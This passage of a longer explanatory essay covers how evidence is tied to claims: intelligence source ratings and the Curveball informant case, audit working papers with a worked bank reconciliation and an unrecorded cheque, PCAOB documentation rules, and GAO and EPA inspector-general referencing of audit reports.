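Analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, which suggests that training may make little difference. This is limited evidence, because only 62 per cent of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales, and few people anywhere handle these codes every day. The experiment also presented the codes without any of their usual context. Samet's captains, who were given a scenario about an attack on a camp, gave the number much more weight than the people who saw bare codes did.

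### The informant called Curveball

The codes are supposed to rate separately whether the source is reliable and whether the information fits what else is known. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq used one word for both.

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had left the country, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons and that he had worked on them. The service would not let Americans question him. It passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's intelligence agency that handled human sources. Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 but did not try to check him. Its officials regarded themselves as a "conduit" and thought that if analysts found the information believable, the source was validated.

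CIA analysts found Curveball's account believable because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound, and his story of a mobile programme designed to dodge inspectors was logical. The estimate therefore stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and it attributed the reports of mobile factories to multiple sources. It described Curveball as an Iraqi defector "deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an official reading the phrase would have thought that the man himself was dependable.

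Much of what was known about him never reached those officials:

- In May 2000 an American on loan to the CIA met him for a medical check and found that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had given his lack of English as a reason for refusing meetings. He also seemed to have a hangover.
- By early 2001 the foreign service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him.
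- In 2001 satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile units were supposed to use. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive them.
- In April 2002 a second foreign service, which believed much of his reporting, said that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally judge to be fabricators.

The "multiple sources" also offered less support than the phrase suggested. Curveball supplied about a hundred reports, and three other people supplied one each. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice declaring one of the three a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his. By July 2002 his information was back in use.

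The doubts grew after the estimate came out. Over lunch in the early autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief that the man was "crazy" and might be making things up, and that the service would deny this in public. At a heated meeting in December, one of the chief's subordinates argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that the reporting was detailed and that another source supported it, and the analyst won. The memorandum on the meeting began with the reasons for believing Curveball and mentioned only towards the end that the foreign service might be downgrading its own view.

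The division chief told investigators that he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, about Curveball in person before Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, and George Tenet, the director, said he had heard of no concerns until well after the main fighting was over. Powell used the claim without knowing of the doubts. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, when he could not explain the wall, and withdrew his reporting that May. Travel records had already shown that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 people at a production site.

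On the Admiralty scale, he should have been rated F, because no American agency had any basis for judging him. An F beside the estimate's central claim might have prompted questions. But an officer could easily have written B2 out of habit, as most did in the 1968 exercises. Worse, the number might have been a 1, because the three other sources seemed to confirm the story at the time.

### A code or a description?

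The prose description "deemed credible" also failed in this case. A source descriptor of the kind ICD 206 now asks for would have had to be more specific, perhaps like this: "An Iraqi émigré whom US officers have not been allowed to question. The service handling him reports erratic behaviour." That gives an official two reasons for caution that a letter rating cannot convey, but the writer has to know them. The CIA did not share the messages about Curveball's behaviour with analysts outside the agency, so an analyst elsewhere could have followed every rule on descriptors and still written a reassuring one.

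An officer might rate the harbour pilot's report in the Karsa example B3. A reader who sees only that code won't know that the pilot had direct access to the berths, when he last saw them, or why he was rated B and not A. He might be honest but short-sighted, or well placed but paid by a rival port. The letter combines authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, which call for different follow-up questions.

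Descriptors are harder to compare than letter ratings. One writer may call an informant "generally dependable" while another calls the same informant "a source who has reported accurately", and nobody has defined which is higher. An analyst with 500 reports cannot sort them by descriptor. Descriptors also give a cautious or enthusiastic writer more room to shade the wording, whereas a writer who gives a source an A has committed to a claim that colleagues can dispute.

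The usual case for codes starts with speed. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* notes that an analyst who sees B2 knows three things before reading the report: the source has a strong record, the information fits other reporting, and nobody has independently confirmed it. Codes also make reports easier to sort, and the captains' agreement on the order of the codes supports this. A letter and a number need no translating, which matters in an alliance with as many languages as NATO has. Codes could also be tested over time by checking whether reports rated B turn out to be true more often than reports rated C, which is much harder to do with assessments written as paragraphs.

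I think sorting is the best of these arguments, but it is also the one that current rating habits weaken most. If three-quarters of the reports are rated B2, as they were in the 1968 exercises, sorting by code leaves most of them in one group. The argument from speed has a similar weakness, because the three things that Pangea Research lists are what B2 means by definition, and many officers evidently don't apply the definitions.

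Samet proposed replacing the pair of ratings with one number, the probability that the report is true, which would take into account the source's record along with everything else. Such numbers can be checked, since about 70 per cent of the reports marked 70 per cent should turn out to be true. Twenty-one of his 37 captains liked the idea of a single scale. But a reader who sees only "40 per cent" cannot tell a good source with an unlikely story from a bad source with a likely one. Samet would have kept separate records of each source's reliability, but only for the people who manage collection. Icard keeps both ratings but does not treat them equally. The officer starts from the credibility of the information and then adjusts it for the source, which is closer to what the captains did.

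Neither change would replace the descriptor. An agency can include both a code in a field that software sorts and a sentence of prose where the official will read it. But when a source turns out to be a fabricator, somebody has to correct both on every report that carries them.

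## How do auditors tie a figure in the accounts to its evidence?

When a figure appears in two working papers, auditors put a reference in each paper to the other, so anyone who corrects the figure in one place can see where else to correct it. By contrast, when Defense HUMINT declared one of the men who backed up Curveball's story a fabricator, it never attached the notice to his report, so analysts had to remember the connection.

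An invented company's balance sheet at 31 December 2025 shows cash of $1,284,300. An investor sees only that number, but the auditor's file has several layers of documents supporting it, the lowest of which is a letter from a bank.

### From the balance sheet down to the bank

The lead schedule is one level below the balance sheet and lists the accounts that make up the cash figure. According to *Lead schedules*, guidance from Audit New Zealand, which audits much of that country's public sector, it got its name because it was traditionally the front page of its section of the file, with the supporting papers behind it. The company in the example reports one figure for cash but has three bank accounts in its general ledger, the master record of its transactions, so its lead schedule for cash lists all three. Their total has to agree with the balance sheet.

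Audit New Zealand's *Audit file requirements* is a checklist that clients can use to complete their own lead schedules. It includes columns for this year's balance, last year's balance and the movement between them, which clients have to explain. Auditors can use these columns to identify questions before they open a bank letter. For example, they would ask why the balance in a payroll account had tripled if the company had the same number of staff.

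Each account has a supporting schedule below the lead schedule, showing how the company arrived at the balance. For a bank account this is usually a reconciliation. The company deducts a cheque from its books on the day it writes it, but the bank doesn't deduct it until the supplier pays it in, which may be a week later. Deposits can lag in the same way. A reconciliation starts from the bank's balance and adjusts for these items to reach the balance in the books.

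The documents at the bottom, in this case the bank's statements and its letter confirming the balance, come from outside the company. Someone calculated or copied every number above them.

### The marks on a working paper

Each working paper has an index number. If cash is section A of the file, the lead schedule might be A, the reconciliation of the operating account A-1, and the bank's letter about that account A-1-1. Most firms can choose their own numbering, because the PCAOB's AS 1215 requires only that the file be organised to link clearly to the significant findings. It doesn't mention lead schedules or tick marks. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits companies that sell to the Pentagon, is stricter with its own staff. *CAM Chapter 04* (2025), part of its audit manual, includes a standard working-paper format and indexing system.

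A cross-reference is an index number beside a figure that leads to the other working paper where the same figure appears. Dummies' *How to Prepare Working Papers for an Audit* recommends cross-references because they save copying. An auditor who needs the bank reconciliations from Section A while working on Section F can write "See bank reconciliations in Section A." A reference in one direction would be enough for that, but references in both directions also let a reader who finds that a piece of evidence is wrong trace every figure that depends on it.

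Auditors record their checks with tick marks. According to McGraw Hill's *Key terms*, a glossary for an auditing textbook, a legend must always explain what the marks mean. The same symbol can mean "added up" in one file and "compared with an invoice" in another, so without a legend a reader can't tell which check the auditor did.

The preparer and the reviewer each initial and date the paper to sign it off. The dates are a small check, since a reviewer who signed on Monday cannot have reviewed work the preparer finished on Wednesday.

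A sign-off alone is weak evidence of the work behind it. Audit teams work from an audit programme, a list of planned procedures, and staff initial each step as they finish it. The appendix to PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, the 2004 original of AS 1215, explains the board's reasoning and warns that auditors should generally not rely on an initialled programme as their only record of a procedure. Some auditors of private companies, who work under a similar standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), also rely on initials alone. Goldman, Landes and Mayes describe an auditor of a pension plan who had to test whether the participants were eligible. He initialled that step of the programme, kept no record of the evidence, and believed he had met the requirement.

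Reviewers also write review notes, which are questions or corrections for the preparer to deal with. The PCAOB expects the team to clear these notes before the firm releases its report. Auditors don't generally have to keep superseded drafts or the notes on them, but they must keep anything that contradicts the conclusions in the final papers. A later reader therefore can't always tell from the file how many questions, if any, the reviewer asked.

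### The cash figure, worked through

R.K., a junior auditor, prepared the cash papers on 3 February 2026, and M.O., her manager, reviewed them on 10 February. Working paper A is the lead schedule.

| Account | 31 Dec 2025 | 31 Dec 2024 | Movement | Ticks | Cross-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | $1,046,900 | $982,300 | $64,600 | | from A-1 |
| Payroll | $187,400 | $181,100 | $6,300 | | from A-2 |
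| Deposit | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | | from A-3 |
| **Total cash** | **$1,284,300** | **$1,213,400** | **$70,900** | F, T | to balance sheet |

Working paper A-1 is the reconciliation of the operating account.

| Item | Amount | Ticks | Cross-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance according to the bank | $1,102,650 | C | from A-1-1, the bank's confirmation |
| Less outstanding cheques | −$71,250 | F, J | from A-1-2, the list of cheques |
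| Plus deposits in transit | $15,500 | J | from A-1-3, the deposit record |
| **Balance according to the books** | **$1,046,900** | F, L | to A |

The sample reconciliation in McGraw Hill's *General Cash Bank Reconciliation* has a legend with the tick marks F, C and L, and R.K. uses those three plus J and T.

| Tick | What R.K. did |
|---|---|
| F | Added up the figures again and got the same total (auditors call this "footing") |
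| C | Compared the balance with the confirmation that the bank sent her |
| J | Looked for each item on the bank's January statement and found it |
| L | Compared the balance with the lead schedule and the general ledger |
| T | Compared the total with the balance sheet |

The list at A-1-2 has four cheques: number 4417 for $31,200, 4422 for $18,650, 4423 for $12,900 and 4425 for $8,500. They total $71,250, and the bank paid all four in January. Subtracting $71,250 from the bank's $1,102,650 and adding $15,500 gives $1,046,900, the ledger balance. The bank also confirmed the payroll account and the deposit, which had no outstanding items, so A-2 and A-3 are short.

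M.O. left one review note, asking when the bank had credited the $15,500. R.K. replied that it was 2 January and added the date to A-1-3, and M.O. closed the note. The date matters because a deposit that is really on its way to the bank on 31 December should arrive within a few days. If this one had arrived on 25 January, the company might not have had the money at the year end.

Reperformance means repeating a calculation or procedure to see whether it gives the recorded result, and its simplest form is adding up a column again. The PCAOB calls checking the arithmetic "recalculation" and uses "reperformance" only for procedures and controls that the company's staff carried out first. If R.K. had built her own reconciliation from the ledger and the bank's records instead of using the company's, she would have been reperforming the reconciliation in the PCAOB's sense.

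### The cheque that isn't on the list

Suppose that on 30 December the company also wrote cheque 4424, for $8,400, and mailed it to a supplier, but nobody entered it in the books. The company's software makes the list of outstanding cheques from the books, so the cheque isn't on the list either.

All of R.K.'s ticks are still correct. The columns add up, and the bank's confirmation matches because the bank hadn't paid the cheque by 31 December. All four cheques on the list cleared in January. The reconciliation agrees with the ledger, and the lead schedule agrees with the balance sheet, because they all come from the same books. The balance sheet balances because the company also failed to record that it owes the supplier $8,400 less.

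The outstanding cheques came to $79,650, so the operating balance should be $1,038,500 and total cash $1,275,900, which is $8,400 less than the company reports.

R.K. missed the cheque because she started each J check from the list and looked for its items on the bank statement. That shows whether the cheques on the list are real. To find out whether any are missing, she has to start from the January statement and check whether the company wrote each paid cheque before the year end. If it did, the cheque should be on the December list. The bank paid cheque 4424 on 9 January. Its number is lower than 4425, which is on the list, so the company probably wrote it in December, and the bank's image of the cheque confirms the date.

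None of R.K.'s other checks would have found it. Checking the sequence of cheque numbers in the books would have shown a gap at 4424, but a cancelled cheque can leave the same gap, so she would still have needed the bank statement to explain it.

Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, a procedure's relevance depends partly on its timing and on whether the auditor designed it to find overstatement or understatement. Among the claims that managers implicitly make when they publish accounts, PCAOB distinguishes the claim that the recorded items exist from the claim that the record is complete. A procedure that starts from the record is good for testing the first claim but nearly useless for the second. The leak log example had the same problem, because every pointer in the report led to a real entry but the account left out page 13.

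Even the right test can miss a cheque. If the supplier didn't deposit it until March, it won't be on the January statement. To save time, the auditor might also look only at January payments over $10,000, which is an ordinary way to select items but would miss a cheque for $8,400. The PCAOB requires auditors to record how they selected the items they inspected, so the reviewer could see that nobody had looked at smaller cheques. The auditor may not treat the large cheques as a sample and project the results onto the rest.

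If R.K. does find the error, she follows the cross-references up from A-1-2 to A-1, then to A and the balance sheet, and every figure that has to change is on that route. The error is about two-thirds of one per cent of cash, so the company may not correct it. If it doesn't, the PCAOB requires the auditor to document the uncorrected error and explain why it doesn't matter, considering its nature as well as its size. Its nature may matter more here, because an $8,400 error is a small problem if a clerk forgot to enter a cheque, but a large one if he wrote the cheque to himself and deliberately left it out.

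### Which evidence counts for more

The Admiralty Code asks an officer to grade each source. Auditors don't use grades, but PCAOB does rank kinds of evidence. In general:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from the company alone.
- The company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information work well.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else.
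- Original documents are more reliable than photocopies or scans, which are only as good as the controls over how somebody made and kept them.

The bank's confirmation ranks high because the bank is independent, knows the balance, and writes directly to the auditor. A bank statement that the client's finance director downloads and emails to the auditor is weaker because the finance director could have edited it. A spreadsheet of balances from the client is weaker still. The finance director's word is the weakest, and the PCAOB doesn't accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence on their own for any relevant claim in the accounts. Collecting more weak evidence doesn't make up for its weakness, so five people in the finance department who all remember a balance of about $1.1 million are no substitute for the bank's confirmation.

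The ranking assumes that evidence comes from its apparent source. McGraw Hill gives the example of Parmalat, the Italian dairy group, whose fraud involved a fictitious bank confirmation for €3.95 billion. A confirmation is strong evidence only if the auditor controls how the request goes out and how the reply comes back. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in detecting forgeries, but they must change their procedures if there are signs that a document is not authentic or has been altered.

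The ranking is not absolute either. The PCAOB staff guide *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) notes that reliability and relevance are interrelated, and that more relevant information can come from a less reliable source. In the case of the missing cheque, the bank's confirmation is the most reliable paper in the file, but it contains nothing about the cheque because the bank hadn't yet seen it on 31 December. A stub in the company's own chequebook would be less reliable but much more useful.

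Cash is also an easy case because a bank holds the evidence. Many other figures depend on somebody's judgment, such as the value of an office building that nobody is trying to sell. The company may hire a valuer, whose report then takes the place of the bank's letter. The PCAOB requires the auditor to look at the valuer's qualifications and at any relationship that would let the company influence the result. The auditor also has to test data that the company gave the valuer and evaluate the method and main assumptions. If the company employs the valuer, the auditor needs more persuasive evidence than if the company has no influence over the valuer. The file for such a figure holds more evidence than the file for cash but leaves more doubt about the figure.

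### Why the client's own reports need testing

Much of what auditors look at is output from the client's computers, such as lists of unpaid invoices, stock records and payroll summaries. The list of outstanding cheques at A-1-2 is one example. The software made this list from the ledger, so the two would agree even if the ledger were wrong. Their agreement is evidence only that the software copied correctly, not that the ledger is right.

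PCAOB therefore requires auditors who use such a report to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. They must also consider whether the report is precise and detailed enough for its purpose. R.K. couldn't have traced anything to the January statement from a list that showed only a total of $71,250, with no cheque numbers.

A report can be wrong because of the data entered or because of how the software produced it. Cheque 4424 is an error of the first kind, since nobody entered it. An error of the second kind would occur if somebody entered every cheque but set the report to stop at 29 December. The ledger would be right, but the list would lack cheques 4424 and 4425, and the reconciliation would be out by $16,900. R.K. would at least ask why, and could run the report again with the right date. Errors of the first kind are worse because the ledger and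 the list both omit the cheque, so the reconciliation still balances.

Testing the controls can take less work when the company produces thousands of reports. The auditor checks, for example, who can change the program that makes the list and whether the program picks out unpaid cheques correctly. These checks give good assurance that the software turns entries into lists properly, but very little that the clerk enters every cheque. For that, the company needs a control over the entries, such as a second person who accounts for every cheque number.

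The bank statement that revealed the missing cheque is strong evidence if R.K. got it from the bank. If the client downloaded it for her, somebody could have removed the line for cheque 4424. The PCAOB recently added a requirement for outside information that a company gives its auditor in electronic form. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that would prevent this.

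The new requirement applies to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so the first ordinary annual audits under it will finish in early 2027. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) has already softened it. PCAOB won't object if an auditor skips the separate testing after concluding that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone changed the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. This spares auditors unnecessary work on low-risk documents. But a competent forger tries to make tampering look unlikely, so the safety of the exception depends on how well the auditor already understands the company's process.

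### Could a stranger follow the file?

The PCAOB's main test for working papers is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could follow them. A note reading "Cash checked to bank, no problems, R.K." would fail because it doesn't show which account R.K. checked, against which document, or whether she looked at the cheques. With A, A-1 and the papers supporting them, that auditor could repeat her work.

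PCAOB adapted the test from GAO's standard for government audits, where GAO auditors had long reviewed work they had taken no part in. Some commenters on the 2003 draft argued that only a partner with many years' experience could understand everything in a file. PCAOB settled on someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting and auditing issues.

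Some of the detailed rules in AS 1215 follow from the test. When auditors inspect documents, the PCAOB requires them to identify which ones, for instance by cheque number. If they take every 40th invoice, they only need to record the source, the starting point and the interval. The PCAOB's example starts with invoice 452, so anyone can work out that the next two are 492 and 532 and pull the same invoices. Auditors have to write more where the risk of a serious error is higher or where the conclusion involved more judgment.

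In 2003, some audit firms worried that the standard would force them to record every conversation and early opinion, making files longer but no better. The PCAOB replied that auditors needn't document each conversation or interim conclusion, but should record a final conclusion for every procedure unless it is obvious from the results.

The audit team must also prepare an engagement completion document, which identifies all the significant findings and issues and either explains them or refers to the papers that do, so that a reviewer can find them without reading the whole file. When the audited company is multinational, working papers from the auditors' foreign office can stay abroad, as long as the office that issues the report has access to them. Before releasing the report, the issuing office must still obtain and review key documents from the foreign office, including a list of the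 significant risks and a schedule of the errors found.

### "We did do it, we just didn't write it down"

When an inspector finds a gap in the working papers, auditors sometimes say they did the work but didn't record it. The PCAOB's first draft of its audit documentation standard, in 2003, borrowed a rule from California law under which a missing record creates a presumption that the auditor didn't do the work, and the auditor has to prove otherwise. Commenters objected that the presumption might affect court cases outside the PCAOB's control, and that auditors couldn't rebut it if the PCAOB refused to accept an oral explanation.

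The PCAOB dropped the word "presumption" but kept most of the substance. A team member's recollection still can't prove on its own that the team did the work. For the bank confirmation, a dated email from the bank might be enough proof. An auditor may use an oral explanation to clarify a written record, such as an ambiguous abbreviation. If the auditor can't show that the team did the work, a separate standard on omitted procedures applies.

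The AICPA's rule is similar, and auditors have had trouble following it. Goldman and colleagues describe a programme, begun in 2014, in which experts reviewed a sample of audits that other accountants had already reviewed. One in four audits had serious failings because of inadequate documentation. In one case, the team had no record of its tests of a client's controls, and the partner argued that doing the tests was enough. In another, the first reviewer had accepted an oral explanation for a missing procedure. The article doesn't describe how the programme chose its sample, so this rate may not hold for private-company audits in general, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that the accounts were wrong.

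### Closing the file, and which rules apply now

The team must finish its procedures, gather its evidence and complete its reviews before the firm releases its report. It must then assemble the final file by the documentation completion date. This deadline used to be 45 days after the release date and is now 14, but the change applies to large firms first.

| Firms that issued audit reports in 2024 for | The 14-day limit applies to financial years beginning on or after | First calendar year affected |
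|---|---|---|
| More than 100 listed companies or other issuers | 15 December 2024 | 2025 |
| 100 or fewer | 15 December 2025 | 2026 |

In October 2026, the time an auditor has to close the file depends on the firm's size. If the company in the example has a large auditor that released its report on 20 February 2026, the auditor had to close the file by 6 March. A small firm that released a report on the same day, for the same financial year, had until 6 April. Small firms still have 45 days for practically all their annual audits, and the shorter limit will apply when they finish their audits of 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets and approves PCAOB's standards, explained in its approval order that the start was staggered because small firms need more time to put systems and procedures in place (SEC, 2024).

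Apart from that limit, the same text of AS 1215 applies to every firm that audits US listed companies. The version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 differs only slightly. One paragraph gives the new title of the standard on omitted procedures, and another rewords a list of matters that firms may document centrally. These edits belong to a larger package on quality control, which PCAOB postponed. PCAOB (2026) changed parts of that package in September but kept the December date.

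The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) gives the PCAOB's reasons for the 14-day deadline. Firms now keep electronic files, which take less time to assemble than paper ones. The shorter deadline could also let inspectors start sooner, and it leaves less time for anyone to alter the papers improperly.

After the documentation completion date, auditors may not delete or discard anything. They may add papers if each addition shows the date, who prepared it and why it was added. If R.K. discovered cheque 4424 in May 2026, she would leave A-1 as it was and add a dated memo explaining the error. A later reader could then see both what the team believed when the firm released its report and what it learned afterwards.

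The PCAOB regards such late additions as likely to be of lower quality than records made at the time, because people forget and staff at both the firm and the client leave. A memo written in May loses little by being late if it describes a bank statement that is still in the file, but it is worth much less if it records what the finance director said in January.

The audit firm must keep the whole file for seven years from the date it releases the report, or longer if the law requires it. Congress set the seven-year minimum in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An intelligence agency has to keep its copy of a web page cited in an ordinary assessment for only one year.

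## Who checks every sentence of a government audit report?

R.K.'s tick marks cover the figures in a set of accounts. A government audit report is mostly prose, and GAO checks the prose as closely as she checked the cash. *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices* (Nordling, Rypdal and colleagues, 2023), a review of GAO's work by foreign auditors, says that GAO has about 3,370 staff and produced 535 reports in the 2022 financial year, on subjects such as health care, transport and government purchasing.

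### From draft to cleared report

A GAO team has several analysts, helped by a methodologist, a lawyer and a communications specialist. They gather documents, interview experts, and may travel to see a ship or an aircraft. Then they write a draft that answers questions set before the work began.

Indexing comes next. GAO staff used to do it on paper, with a marked-up draft and binders of evidence, and now link each sentence to its evidence electronically. The referencer, who comes from outside the team, then rules on each sentence. According to GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, analysts also attest every two weeks to their independence from what they audit, so that, for example, nobody with a loan from a federal programme audits that programme.

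GAO's public account stops at the verdict on each sentence. The inspector general's office at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), an internal watchdog that follows GAO's Yellow Book, has published more about what happens next. Its referencers write comments, the team answers them, and the referencer clears each comment once the answer is good enough. *Measuring the Quality of OIG Reports* (Bronstrup and Gilbride, 2006) describes the marks that the office's handbook required. The referencer put a coloured-pencil tick over each figure, date, legal citation and proper name that the evidence supported. The referencer also had to state that the opinions and conclusions were reasonable and that the recommendations followed from them.

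Suppose a team writes this about an invented highways agency:

> In 2025 the agency inspected 312 of its 480 bridges. Officials blamed the shortfall on a lack of inspectors.

The team links the figure 312 to working paper C-4, which contains the agency's inspection records, and 480 to C-2, which contains its list of bridges. It links the second sentence to D-7, which contains interview notes.

| Referencer's comment | How the team clears it |
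|---|---|
| C-4 has 312 inspections, but nine bridges appear twice | Changes 312 to 303 |
| C-2 lists 486 bridges, not 480 | Adds a link to C-3, which shows that six closed before 2025; the sentence stays as it was |
| D-7 records one regional manager, who also mentioned a broken inspection truck | Names the manager's position and adds the truck |

The passage now reads:

> In 2025 the agency inspected 303 of its 480 bridges. A regional manager blamed the shortfall on a lack of inspectors and a broken inspection truck.

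The change from "officials" to "a regional manager" helps readers judge how credible a comment is. Bronstrup and Gilbride found EPA reports that used "official" even for junior staff, which made credibility hard to judge. A job title gives readers some of the information that a source descriptor gives in an intelligence report.

Sometimes a sentence matches its evidence, but the evidence is poor. The 2024 Yellow Book, which Deschutes County (2024) reprinted for its audit committee, lets the team look for independent corroboration, narrow the audit so that it no longer needs the weak evidence, disclose the weakness in the report, or present it as a separate finding. If duplicates filled the highways agency's records, a separate finding might be the best choice, since Congress would want to know that the agency cannot count its own inspections.

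### Do the standards require it?

*Assessing the Quality of the Independent Referencing Process During Fiscal Year 2011* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2012) quotes the Yellow Book's definition of referencing, which covers more than fact-checking. An experienced auditor who is independent of the audit checks that the report gives facts, figures and dates correctly, that the evidence in the file adequately supports the findings, and that the conclusions and recommendations "flow logically from the evidence". The last check requires more than following links to the evidence. Even if every sentence about the bridges were right, a recommendation to hire 40 inspectors could still be wrong if the broken truck caused most of the delay.

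That wording is from an earlier edition, but it has very probably not changed. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) describes the main changes as a new chapter on managing quality and extra guidance for financial audits. The rules on reporting on performance audits are in a different chapter.

Referencing appears to be recommended rather than required. In 2012, the EPA office said that the standards and its own policy obliged it to perform quality assurance, and that it did part of this by referencing. The 2024 edition of the standards requires each audit office to design a system of quality management around its own size and risks. Reviews of an audit's main judgments by someone outside the team are optional. GAO followed up in December 2025 with a guide, *Establishing and Maintaining a System of Quality Management*.

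Two duties do apply to every office, though an office could meet both without a referencer. Auditors must keep records that pass the experienced-auditor test, which PCAOB borrowed from GAO. They should also assess the evidence as a whole and not use any that is inadequate.

GAO might hesitate to require a reviewer from outside the audit because small offices may not have one. Deschutes County, Oregon, has two internal auditors. They index their reports to the evidence and do a second review, and outsiders inspect their work every three years. But they had never had a review by someone outside the audit because, as they told their committee, "we're both involved in all audits".

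### What eleven managers thought of being checked

Bronstrup and Gilbride looked at 26 reports that the EPA office issued between October 2005 and March 2006. The referencers' comments were in the working papers, but for 11 of the reports nobody could find the indexed copy with the tick marks. Without that copy, a later reader couldn't tell whether the referencer had checked every line. The referencers may well have done so and kept the paper copies, but auditors make the same defence when they say they did work that they didn't document.

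They were also uneasy that referencers came from the same part of the office as the teams they checked, and that a recruit could reach the usual grade for the job with as little as two years' experience. They recommended a central group of experienced referencers, and the office began to set one up.

By fiscal year 2011, that central staff was referencing 81 reports a year. The EPA Office of Inspector General then surveyed 11 managers (six project managers and the five directors above them) about 21 of those reports, though not all of them answered every question.

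| Question | Yes | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Were the types of comment consistent from one referencer to the next? | 8 | 11 |
| Are you more confident that the evidence supports your facts? | 9 | 11 |
| Did the comments improve your report? | 8 | 11 |
| Did referencing take a reasonable time? | 10 | 11 |
| Did it take longer than the official target? | 5 | 10 |
| Is the process effective and efficient? | 7 | 10 |
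| Could anything lessen the burden on your team? | 9 | 10 |

The target for a draft was about 10 business days from the start of the referencer's review until the team had cleared the comments. For a final report with few changes, it was about two business days. Neither target included the time a report waited for a referencer, and some managers complained more about that wait than about the review.

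These are good ratings from the people who received the service, but they measure only satisfaction. The project manager who ran the survey was on temporary assignment to the quality assurance staff whose work it covered, and the office noted that the survey didn't amount to an audit. Nobody counted how many errors the referencers had caught, although researchers have made such counts for reviews inside financial audit teams.

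Some managers complained that referencers commented out of personal preference, when nothing in the report was wrong or unsupported. For example, one referencer might object to how a team had indexed a spreadsheet while another accepted it. Other managers said that referencers edited the prose or questioned the scope of the audit, which the managers considered their own responsibility.

Teams responded by over-indexing, attaching more and more links in the hope of drawing fewer comments. This took time and, according to the survey, didn't seem to work. ODNI's warning against exhaustive source listings also applies here.

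One manager called the process effective but inefficient, because the team, the project manager, the director and the referencer all checked the same indexes before the report went to the editors and lawyers. Repeated checks of the same links are wasteful if each person does them properly, and can do harm if everyone leaves the careful checking to the next person.

Under the office's policy, the central staff still referenced each report only selectively, whereas GAO's referencers rule on every sentence. One manager said that teams couldn't see which parts the referencer had looked at, but thought nothing significant had slipped through. A reader who knows only that an independent auditor referenced a report therefore doesn't know how much of it the auditor checked against the evidence.

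### Why the referencers wouldn't join earlier

Several managers asked the referencers to get involved during the research, meet the team and learn the subject. This is reasonable, because a referencer who sees a flawed spreadsheet in the second month can warn the team before they base a chapter on it, instead of having to reject the finished chapter.

The referencers refused to join projects at the start because they wanted to stay independent. Someone who helped choose the method would later have to judge that choice, and would have a reason to find it sound. They would still answer questions at any time and give advice on indexing. They also turned down requests to check only links, to review less important reports more lightly, and to skip the final version when little had changed. They argued that every report had to be accurate because the office generally posts its reports online.

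The referencers were more flexible about suggestions. When asked, they agreed to suggest ways to resolve their own comments where possible, for example by pointing to another working paper that supported the sentence or offering wording closer to the evidence. This saves days of correspondence, but it also means that referencers sometimes approve a sentence they partly wrote. The office evidently thought the benefit was worth this small loss of independence.

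Their refusal to join early looks right for a final check, though it means somebody else has to catch design problems in time. Supervisors are supposed to do this, but at the EPA office they didn't always settle such problems before the draft was finished.

### The report that never came out

A referencer starts from a draft, so if a manager removes a chapter, its links go too, and every remaining sentence can still pass. R.K. had a similar blind spot when she checked only the cheques on the company's list. In *Quality Assurance Review of Two Assignments* (2008), the EPA Office of Inspector General examined two cases of its own.

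The first began in April 2004. A team set out to test whether EPA considered the effects of its programmes on poor and minority communities, as a 1994 presidential order required, and chose the Acid Rain Program as its example. Under that programme, power plants can acquire allowances to emit more sulphur dioxide, so the national total may fall while the air near some plants does not improve. During 2005 the office's science adviser repeatedly objected to the team's analysis. He thought pollution readings varied too much within a year for a comparison of two years to show a real change. The office's statistician thought there was little chance of bias.

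In August 2005 the adviser became acting deputy inspector general, which put him above both the team's director and the head of the division. He had earlier supervised EPA laboratories with responsibilities under the Acid Rain Program.

The team redrafted the report without any recommendations about that programme and asked only for general guidance. A referencer checked the draft, the team cleared the comments, and the office sent it to EPA on 9 September 2005. The office spent about 1,125 staff days on the project and had a final version dated 15 December ready, but never issued it. The 2008 review describes the former science adviser as a key player in that decision.

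If his objection was sound, the referencer had passed an analysis that didn't support its findings, which the Yellow Book's definition is supposed to prevent. If he was wrong, the office shelved a properly supported report. Either way, referencing had finished months before the decision, and it included no later step at which anyone would ask why the report hadn't been published. The person who headed the division in 2007 learned of it only in late June of that year, while preparing testimony for a Senate subcommittee.

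In the second case, Congress had asked about spending on Superfund, EPA's programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. The office published its report on 28 February 2006 and deleted a chapter the same day. According to that chapter, Superfund managers had either not adopted key practices for managing performance or not acted on information about the programme's efficiency, and so might have missed chances to save money.

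The published report is one of the 26 that Bronstrup and Gilbride scored later that year. They gave reports four points for evidence if documents supported the main findings, three for analysis or observation, and one for testimony. The Superfund report got the full four, and the scoring system had no deduction for a missing chapter.

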